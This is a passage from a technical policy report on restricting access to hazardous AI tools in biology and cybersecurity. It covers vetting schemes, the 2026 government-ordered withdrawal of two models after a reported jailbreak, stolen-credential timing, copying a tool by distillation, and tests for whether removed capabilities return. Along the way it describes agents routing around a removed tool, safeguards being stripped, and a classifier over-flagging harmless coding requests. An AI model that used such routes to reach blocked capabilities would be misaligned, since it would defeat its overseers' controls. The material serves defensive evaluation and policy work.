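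Hosted access isn't always enough for researchers, who sometimes need the weights to reproduce a result, review a paper or build on a model. Carter and Butchello want owners to treat these as legitimate reasons for fuller access wherever possible. For a high-risk tool, each exception creates a copy that the owner can't recall, so it would be safer to let reviewers examine the model inside a protected system that blocks downloads.

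#### Fair rules and small developers

A publication record and a well-known university are easy to check, but these criteria favour established people. Carter and Butchello warn that they disadvantage newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to help judge what applicants submit, rather than automated checks alone. That person needs time and some knowledge of the field, so fair vetting costs more than checking email addresses.

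Many developers of biological tools are small academic groups that can't afford to control who uses them. A graduate student may build a tool and then leave, with nobody to answer applications the next year. Carter and Butchello also describe a small organisation that expected to spend staff time on every applicant and might have to pay lawyers to write user agreements.

One proposal is for shared platforms to host tools and check users on the developers' behalf, with funders helping to pay for the computers. A platform could approve a researcher once for several tools and apply the same criteria to everyone. But it would be costly to run, and foreign scientists might hesitate to use one owned by the US government. A platform holding dozens of hazardous tools would also be an attractive target for thieves.

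### Letting institutions vouch for their researchers

Another way to reduce the owner's work is to have universities and companies vet their own staff. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, base their proposal on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. It has three tiers, but these are layers of checks on the same user rather than levels of access:

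1. The researcher's institution confirms their identity, role and intended use of the tool. The host decides which institutions to trust and rejects anyone on official lists of sanctioned people and organisations.
2. The host screens the tool's output for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions. If it finds something that doesn't fit the researcher's stated purpose, it can hold back the output until a person has reviewed it.
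3. The host looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged outputs or a gradual move away from the declared project. A person has to decide before the host suspends anyone.

Suppose two researchers generate sequences resembling a flu virus. One has said she is developing flu vaccines, so a reviewer lets her continue. The other has said he is analysing mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, so his results lead to a closer investigation. The screening software only has to flag sequences that call for an explanation. It doesn't have to predict whether a sequence is dangerous, which Feldman and colleagues think current methods can't do reliably.

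A riskier tool requires a more trustworthy institution. A host might accept many universities for a small protein model but only those with strong oversight for a model that can design whole genomes. Independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them, and the institution would then share responsibility for what they did.

Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems unfair, and a refusal doesn't seem very informative. A university may refuse because it has no staff to supervise outsiders, or because nobody there knows the applicant. If hosts counted refusals against applicants, one overworked office could make it harder for a researcher to get access anywhere.

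The proposal also relies on institutions to examine their own people honestly. Institutions have some incentive to do this because repeated misuse could end access for all their researchers, but they also want those researchers to get results. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution and that a real researcher could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. They expect the system to work best against people acting alone. The system can't control a model that people run on their own computers.

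### Releasing sensitive data in tiers

Sometimes an owner has to hand over a dataset rather than answer requests about it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a study in which AI tools redesigned proteins of concern and the redesigned proteins got past the screening systems of DNA synthesis companies. The researchers worked with the companies and others to improve the systems before publishing. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the findings, but someone could also have used them to evade screening.

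Microsoft arranged for a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to control access. Scientists give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Before they receive anything, approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

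This arrangement addresses two of the objections to company-run programmes. A specialist committee decides who gets access, rather than the company that produced the research. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently, so access doesn't depend on a small research group finding money each year. The plan also covers what happens if IBBIS closes or if the information stops being dangerous.

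But once scientists have the files, IBBIS can't see how they use them or be sure of getting every copy back, so nearly all the protection comes from choosing the right people. If a scientist only needs to test whether a screening system catches certain sequences, a tool that runs the test on IBBIS's server would reveal much less than the files do.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for life sciences research, including analysing genes and proteins and planning experiments. Like GPT-5.6-Cyber, it provides a specialised capability through a hosted model, but users select it directly instead of having a general model call it as a tool.

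OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 to selected customers such as Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that customers then had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict access to approved users in secure systems. Only businesses in the United States could apply.

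The programme has since expanded to academic laboratories at US universities and added a second level of access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers. The Discovery tier uses an older model for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for more advanced biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers need further approval to use the Research tier.

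OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery users have the weaker model. As in NTI's hosted column, closer oversight partly replaces proof about the user, which could let OpenAI admit more people to Discovery without examining each organisation as thoroughly.

An organisation's representative applies, and a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before OpenAI activates access. The administrator then gives permission to particular users. One laboratory's approval doesn't cover the rest of its university, and nobody may pass the model's capabilities on to outside customers. Academic laboratories use the model through OpenAI's applications and can't connect it to their own software. This limits automated use, but it also prevents them from building the larger research systems that a company with separate approval could build.

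Researchers can also apply for fewer biology restrictions on general models. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its cyber one, according to the page for its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to have controls against misuse by their own staff, name someone who oversees access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can't see what happens inside a customer's laboratory, so it depends on the customer to notice problems there.

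### Legal duties

A customer who signs these terms has a contractual duty to follow them. Laws governing whom the tool's owner may admit are less common. In the United States, the federal government has mainly relied on voluntary cooperation, combined with the threat of export controls.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, invited developers of the most advanced models to let the government examine the models before release. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licences, as Mills (2026) explains in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. But in *License to model* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer questions how voluntary the process is, because the government can respond to a release with immediate export controls.

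Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the U.S. government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everybody. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. By August, Fable 5 was back in general use.

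This binding order restricted access to a hosted model by nationality rather than by users' training, purpose or institutional approval. A provider that doesn't know its users' nationalities can obey such an order only by blocking everyone. Keeping verified records of users could make a future order less disruptive, but it would also give the government more information to demand.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the grounds for a worldwide licence requirement unprecedented, and reported that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had gone to court to overturn the order. If the government can treat remote use of a model as an export, the same power might also cover specialised tools on other companies' servers.

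California, New York and Illinois also have binding laws on the most powerful models. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A company can be open about its safety plans and still have wide discretion over whom it approves. In September, members of Congress introduced the American AI Security Act, which Mills expects would add mandatory federal requirements if it passed.

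US law is stricter about dangerous biological materials. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, institutions that handle certain pathogens and toxins must register, appoint a responsible official and control who has access, while the government checks individuals for security risks. Feldman and colleagues suggest that federal agencies could extend this division of labour to biological AI tools by making research grants conditional on similar checks. They think this probably wouldn't need new legislation. The requirement would reach most American universities, but not private companies that take no federal money or laboratories abroad.

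## Withdrawing access and what it leaves behind

A tool's owner may revoke a user's access because the user has broken the rules, someone has stolen the user's password, or a government has ordered it. A server can refuse a request in a fraction of a second. Finding every route by which the user reaches the tool takes longer, and any route the owner overlooks stays open.

### From suspicion to cut-off

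Someone first has to notice a problem. The owner's logs may show it, for example if an account that normally sends twenty requests a day sends thousands overnight. A customer may also report a stolen laptop, or an outside researcher may report a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

The owner then decides how much access to withdraw. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access to its cyber programme, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing makes sense when the evidence is weak. While it investigates, the company could move a red team down to the tier for defensive work, where the team could still analyse malware.

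Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring jailbreaks on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they need and how easily others could find them. A tool's owner could use similar scores to decide whether to suspend one account, one function or the whole tool.

A provider can withdraw access without suspecting misuse, under a rule that software can enforce. From September 1, 2026, OpenAI returned individual members of its cyber programme to standard access if they did not log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey's secret stays on a physical device, so a thief can't easily capture it with a fake login page or copy it to another computer.

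Next, the owner cancels the user's passwords and keys. The owner also has to cancel the permission behind them, or an administrator at the customer's company could create a new key. Sessions that are already running need separate attention, because if the server checks permission only at login, an automated agent that started work in the evening could continue all night.

Finally, the owner has to close the indirect routes. Customers in Anthropic's programme can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, and some reach the models through other companies' platforms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a provider might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stops it. The firm advises customers to check their software for old model names and automatic fallback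 rules. Closing the routes is much easier if they all end at a server the owner runs, because the owner can refuse requests there. If a cloud company runs its own copy, the owner has to ask that company to refuse them.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

Suppose that a thief copies a key from Tarn, the fictional billing-software company, and nobody notices. The key lasts seven days, the longest that Anthropic currently allows for the Defense tier in its developer console. If the theft is equally likely at any moment *t* of the key's life *T*, the average time the thief has left is

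(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *t*) d*t* = *T*/2.

Misuse can therefore last up to 7 days, and 3.5 days on average.

The thief has less time if the server checks at every request whether the owner has cancelled the key. Access then ends when someone notices the theft and cancels it. If that takes *D* days, and *D* is no longer than the key's life, the average is

*D* − *D*²/(2*T*).

The second term accounts for keys that expire before anyone notices the theft. Misuse lasts about 22 hours on average with a delay of one day, and about 2.4 days with a delay of three days. The check helps little if the owner rarely notices thefts within a week.

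Shorter-lived credentials help even when nobody is monitoring for misuse. A credential that expires after an hour gives a thief half an hour on average. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing API keys in the Defense tier, and it recommends a system that lets a customer's software prove its identity and receive temporary credentials instead. Expiry protects against a copied key, but it does little if a thief controls the customer's computer, because the thief can request a new credential whenever the old one expires.

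How much the thief can take also depends on the request rate. A program sending 10,000 requests an hour would collect 840,000 answers in 3.5 days, but only 700 under a limit of 200 requests a day. A limit that honest users rarely reach may therefore protect a database or a synthesis planner better than replacing keys more often.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models led to an unusually well-documented withdrawal. Anthropic had released the models on June 9, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders.

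On Thursday night, Amazon told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down in a 1 p.m. call, with no explanation of the threat.

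A Commerce Department letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An Associated Press report in Newsday called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

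Monitoring services kept copies of the notices that followed. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains Anthropic's notice, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) contains the one from AWS. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) contains a notice from Netlify, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models.

| Event | Time after the letter arrived |
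|---|---|
| Anthropic announces the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 4½ hours |
| Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |
| The government lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| The government lifts the controls | 18 days |
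| Fable 5 returns to the public | 19 days |

The companies may have posted their notices some time after access ended, so the table doesn't show exactly when each route closed. But customers worldwide lost access to the model within one evening, about a day after Amazon's call. Fable 5 had been public for three days by then, and users kept whatever they had obtained from it.

#### Was there a good reason?

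The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

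Anthropic had a stake in that result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. Two outside experts also supported the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those other public models pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. On the public evidence, this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

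The comparison doesn't settle the government's broader worry. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a better jailbreak might have reached much more dangerous abilities. Albergotti (2026) made this point on the first night in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, arguing that no model has ever avoided being jailbroken, so if Mythos is a great risk, Fable may be too. Others thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Fortune (2026) quoted a security researcher who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

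#### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that sessions already in progress began to fail. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that the order would weaken American cyber defences, because defenders would lose one of their best models while attackers could still use others.

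Some problems remained after access returned. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers had also learned that a tool could disappear in an evening. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw another possible shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Businesses may respond by keeping a downloadable model as a backup.

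The withdrawal might have been less disruptive if Mythos 5's specialised exploit skills had been in a separate tool. Anthropic could have switched that tool off and left Fable 5 available for writing, research and most programming. But Amazon's researchers mainly got Fable 5 to find flaws in code, and any good programming model needs that ability in its weights, so an order against flaw-finding would still have affected the main model.

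### Who can order a withdrawal

A tool's owner can withdraw access under its own terms, and the June case showed that the US government can force it to do so. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect without public consultation, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

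Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. He also warned that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

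The department's legal claim to this power over hosted models is doubtful. Export law can treat the "release" of technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access amounts to release because users can train another model on the answers. It finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude compiled software even though people can reverse engineer it with enough effort.

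The owner of a hazardous external tool may have a weaker defence than Anthropic did. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat individual outputs as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Most of a general model's outputs contain no such information, but a planner for hazardous compounds might produce it every day and would clearly be releasing it to the user.

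In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the government clearer authority by extending export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access in November, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns advanced chips and servers, not the use of models.

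Officials can also influence access without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carried a CNBC report that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases.

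The government's partial reversal on June 26 was easier to carry out than the original order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the new letter listed more than a hundred organisations that could use Mythos 5, and included their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to check only each user's employer, which is much simpler than establishing each user's nationality. An owner who already records which organisation each user belongs to could follow such an order within hours and keep serving everyone on the list.

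### What the user keeps

Revoking access to a tool or deleting entries from its database doesn't erase the answers that users have saved or the skills they have learned. A chemist who has worked with a synthesis planner for a year will remember many of its routes and may have learned why others fail. Revocation also can't disable copies that someone has made of a removable module.

The owner can sometimes reduce the value of what the user took. If logs show that a thief obtained an exploit for a hospital's software, the owner can warn the developer, and the exploit stops working wherever people install the patch. Knowledge about a pathogen has no equivalent fix. Even for software, the owner needs the logs to know what was taken. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, but an owner who deletes everything after 30 days may be unable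 to reconstruct a theft discovered in the sixth week.

#### Training a copy on the tool's answers

Distillation, which Lee and colleagues used to make unlearning more durable, can also copy a tool. A user who saves enough of the tool's answers can train another model on them, and the tool's owner can't withdraw the skill from that model's weights. This is harder if the model starts without knowledge of the subject, but Li and colleagues found in their work on preemptive unlearning that such a model can still learn it from new training data.

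According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign AI companies such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models through systematic questioning. This is a competitor's accusation, and it doesn't establish how much of a specialised skill someone could copy from a narrow tool. Copying a narrow tool would probably take fewer questions than copying a general model, since there is less to learn.

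The chemistry model mentioned earlier was fine-tuned on 1.28 million questions and answers. At 1,000 questions a day, an approved user would need about three and a half years to collect that many. A thief sending 10,000 an hour would need a little over five days, less than the full life of a seven-day key. A useful copy might require far fewer examples, so these figures don't set a safe limit. Because sending requests faster shortens the collection time so much, the owner should restrict the number of requests and watch for several accounts that together cover a subject methodically.

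Worked answers also make better training examples than verdicts do, especially if the tool explains its reasoning.

#### Finding another tool

A user who loses access may switch to another tool. Opus 4.8 could find the flaws that Amazon reported, and Axios reported that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled it, which nobody can withdraw. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the voluntary review of advanced models that the White House planned in August exempted open models, so it wouldn't have covered these substitutes.

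Revocation therefore takes away only what the tool offers beyond the best available substitute. If an open-weight model will match the tool in eight months, cutting a user off today denies them at most eight months of extra help. Critics of the June order were only partly right that attackers had alternatives. That was true of the findings in Amazon's report, but Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, so someone who had reached those abilities would have lost something by being cut off.

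### When ending future help still matters

A user who saved the tool's answers may still be unable to finish a long project without it. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the user gets each one right 95% of the time with the tool and 80% without it. If errors are independent and the user can't retry, revoking access after step 20 reduces the chance of getting the other 30 steps right from about 21% (0.95³⁰) to about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). Revoking it after step 45 reduces the chance of getting the last five right only from 77% to 33%.

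The percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on acting early. They also exaggerate the effect in software, where retrying is much easier than in a laboratory. A saved answer can't correct mistakes the user makes later, and Zhang and colleagues' study weakly suggests that correcting mistakes was a large part of how models helped novices.

Revocation also works better when the data go out of date. A list of unpatched software flaws becomes less useful with every patch, so a former user's copy may be nearly useless after a year. A virus's genetic sequence will be just as accurate in ten years, so revoking access after the first download is too late.

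## Testing whether the capability is really outside the model

A customer, a regulator or the developer's own safety team may have to decide whether to accept a finished system. They can't tell from one low score whether the capability is really outside the model, because the model may have refused to answer or the tester may have given it too little time. The tester has to run the same tasks under several conditions and compare the results.

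### The test conditions

The tester starts with the original model, which has the capability, and the cleared model, from which the developer has removed it. A developer who filtered the training data may never have trained a full-size original, so the tester can instead compare two smaller models, one trained on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. This comparison can't show what a large model would infer from the remaining text.

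Both models attempt the tasks in four conditions:

1. with no tool
2. with the approved tool
3. after the owner has withdrawn the tool
4. with documents from elsewhere in the context, but without the approved tool

The tester then trains both models further and repeats the first and fourth conditions. The fourth is worth repeating because none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

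Withdrawal of the tool needs tests both in a new conversation and partway through a task. Partway through a task, the tool's earlier answers are still in the context, so a good score may only reflect information the user already had. A good score in a new conversation means that the model itself has the capability, that it can reach saved results, or that the connection to the tool is still open.

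| Comparison | What it isolates | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original and cleared model, both without the tool | How much of the capability the developer removed | The cleared model does nearly as well |
| Original and cleared model, both with the tool | Whether the removal damaged the model's ability to use the tool | Approved users get much worse results from the cleared model |
| Cleared model with the tool and after withdrawal | What the tool contributes | The score barely falls |
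| Cleared model after withdrawal and before it ever had the tool | What the tool leaves behind | The score in a new conversation is clearly higher after withdrawal |
| Cleared model with outside documents and with the tool | Whether a substitute can replace the tool | Documents that anyone can get bring the score close to the tool's |
| Cleared model before and after further training | Whether the removal lasts | Most of the capability returns for little effort |

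The tester should replace words like "nearly" and "clearly" with numerical thresholds before seeing any scores. Having people attempt the tasks with the outside documents but no model also helps, since the documents may account for most of the result. Raeesi and Roed's three-state audit covers some of these comparisons for single deleted facts, but it doesn't include further training or outside documents.

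### Two measures

The first measure is tool dependence:

tool dependence = score with the tool − score after withdrawal.

High tool dependence is a good sign only if the model scores low once the tool is withdrawn. A model that drops from 90% to 60% and one that drops from 45% to 15% both have a tool dependence of 30 points, but the first can still do most of the tasks without the tool.

The recovery fraction measures how much of the removed capability comes back:

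recovery fraction = (score after retraining − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal).

It is 0 if nothing returns and 1 if everything does. Jin and colleagues published the scores needed to calculate it for REX, their method of moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. Their original Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% on WMDP's biology questions, so the result for REX is

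(42.8 − 32.4) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 10.4 / 50.8 ≈ 20%.

| Method | After removal | After fine-tuning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached | 32.4% | 42.8% | 20% |
| REX, fine-tuned after their deletion | 32.4% | 63.0% | 60% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 76.0% | −6% |

The 60% in the second row is the relevant figure for someone who downloads the public model. The result also varies between models. On Intern-S2, the same calculation gives 47% for REX with the experts attached.

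NPO removed the least knowledge of the four methods, so there was almost nothing to recover, which gave it the best recovery fraction in the table. Testers should therefore never report the recovery fraction without the score after removal.

None of these figures describes a determined adversary, who would train the model on the relevant subject instead of ordinary instructions. Such training makes the fraction harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the material afresh. For facts, the tester can use Deeb and Roger's method of retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. For a skill, the tester can compare the amount of training needed by the cleared model and by a model that never had the skill.

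### How multiple-choice scores mislead

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, more than the 42.8% REX scored after fine-tuning. A model could therefore rise from 32% to 43% by getting better at multiple-choice tests, without learning any biology. These scores alone don't show how much of REX's recovery came from better test-taking.

O'Brien and colleagues reduce this problem with two stricter versions of the test, one multiple-choice and the other closer to a fill-in test, but the results sometimes conflicted. Models with circuit breaking scored lower, which is better here, on the multiple-choice version, while filtered models scored lower on the fill-in version. When the researchers disturbed the filtered models' activations directly, the multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but the fill-in scores did not. They suspect that the attack had brought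 out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A tester who used only one format could have reached the wrong conclusion about which defence worked better. It therefore makes sense to use both, and to read some written answers when the results conflict.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

A model that refuses to answer can look like one that lacks the knowledge to answer. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released software that helps testers tell the two apart in open-weight models. The software tests a model, removes its tendency to refuse, and tests it again.

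The toolkit measures knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, it uses WMDP and reads off which of the four options the model considers most probable, so even a model that would have refused gives an answer. For willingness, it uses 1,111 open-ended harmful requests, and another model judges whether each reply complies. It then multiplies the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

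The safety gap is how much this number changes when the safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues tried the toolkit on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% beforehand and reached up to 95% afterward. At 85% accuracy, that change would raise the product of accuracy and compliance from about 0.04 to 0.81.

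If a developer has really removed the knowledge, the model's accuracy should stay low after it stops refusing. But multiplying accuracy by compliance doesn't correct for guessing. A model that knows nothing but complies with 95% of requests would still get 25% of answers right by chance and score 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. Testers should therefore subtract chance accuracy before multiplying. The researchers also point out that they measure accuracy on harmless questions and compliance on dangerous ones, and a model may be less accurate on the dangerous ones.

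### Complete tasks in biology

Factual questions also miss practical skill, so several tests from 2026 have models carry out whole tasks with software tools.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three laboratory-related tasks, including writing a program for a liquid-handling robot. Biologists with relevant experience had up to five hours for each task, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. Every model beat the median biologist on every task for which it had a score. The researchers also ran one model's programs on a real robot, and all three attempts assembled the intended DNA. The model did better on the robot than in simulation, apparently because a person passed error messages back to it until the program ran.

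Testers have to separate refusals from failures in these tasks too. Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of their scores, but three of the newer models refused every attempt at the most clearly dual-use task, so the test can't measure their ability at it. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, where seven of 15 models refused everything. An acceptance test needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

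Cai and colleagues divided a protein design project into a planning task and eight practical steps, some of which used specialised design software. Models received the correct answers to earlier steps, so a mistake in one step didn't affect the next. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete every practical step at least once in ten tries. Its success rates were 100% on four steps and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% on the others. Multiplying these rates, as the researchers suggest, gives a less than 3% chance of completing all eight steps in a row.

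Scoring each step also shows what the model itself contributes. Human experts were at least as good as the leading models at running the design software, but scored 55% on planning the project, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%. If an owner withdrew the software, users would still have the model's help with planning.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same tasks with and without tools, which neither of those benchmarks does. It had 15 models propose changes to proteins in 30 scenarios, first alone and then with six specialised tools over several rounds, and scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements. A score of 0 means a proposal is no more hazardous than the average measured change, and a score of 1 means it is one standard deviation more hazardous. The combined score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with them.

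That gain is modest, and some of it may not come from the tools, because the models with tools also had more rounds to revise their answers. Wang and colleagues tried giving models the extra rounds without the tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects. The largest gain, 0.47, was for Claude Fable 5, which had refused 87 of 90 attempts. In one scenario where the tools measured the wrong properties, some models did worse with them. Low tool dependence can therefore mean that the tool was a poor match for the task, so the tester should check that the tool helps before concluding that the model doesn't need it.

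### Complete tasks in cybersecurity

Removing tools has had very different effects in cybersecurity tests, depending on what remained. *OpenSage* (2026) reports that performance on 300 tasks involving software flaws dropped substantially when researchers replaced all of an agent's tools with a plain command line. In *Co-RedTeam* (2026), removing either the code-browsing tools or the security documents consistently lowered performance.

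Removing a tool lowered scores only slightly in a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes and similar offices. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, removed either the tool for running Python programs or the one for running system commands. The two agents soon found that they could run Python from the command line, or system commands from inside Python. A tester who removes a tool should check the records of what the model did afterward, because a score that holds up may come from another route to the same function rather than from the weights.

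None of these studies tested a model whose developer had tried to remove the capability, so they show how to run the comparison but not whether such a model would pass it.

### What the tester's budget hides

A model that fails a task may succeed with more money, more attempts or a hint. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports meaningful gains when the budget for each task rose from $1 to $5. Giving agents feedback after a failed attempt raised success rates by another 5 to 7 percentage points. Without feedback, agents that retried failed tasks failed most of them again. An attacker can learn from failures, so a tester who allows only one unassisted attempt will underestimate the risk.

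Seah and colleagues found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. But removing the Python tool multiplied the tokens used on one set of tasks by 13 for one agent and by 120 for the other. Tests run after a tool is withdrawn therefore need their own generous token limit, or the tester may mistake a slower method for an inability to do the task.

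Repeated attempts matter because results vary by chance. In the same set of tasks, about half had both successes and failures across ten attempts. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* ≈ 26%, the chance of ten straight failures is still 5%, so a tester who sees ten failures can't confidently rule out a success rate of 25%.

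Some attempts fail because the test is faulty. Seah and colleagues searched the records of failed attempts for signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or blocked internet access, and found them in 13% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file. Such faults can make a dangerous model look safe, so the tester should first confirm that the original model or a person can complete every task.

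### Checking the service

To check that revocation works everywhere, the tester can open an approved account and connect it by every route the owner supports, including the website, API keys, linked cloud accounts and an automated job already running. The owner then revokes the account, and the tester sends a harmless request by each route every minute and records the time of the last successful request on each. Revocation has failed if any request succeeds after the agreed deadline.

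The formula for repeated attempts also applies here. If the server refuses all 300 test requests, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would get through. But this result applies only to the routes tested, and a partner's server that the tester overlooked could still accept every request.

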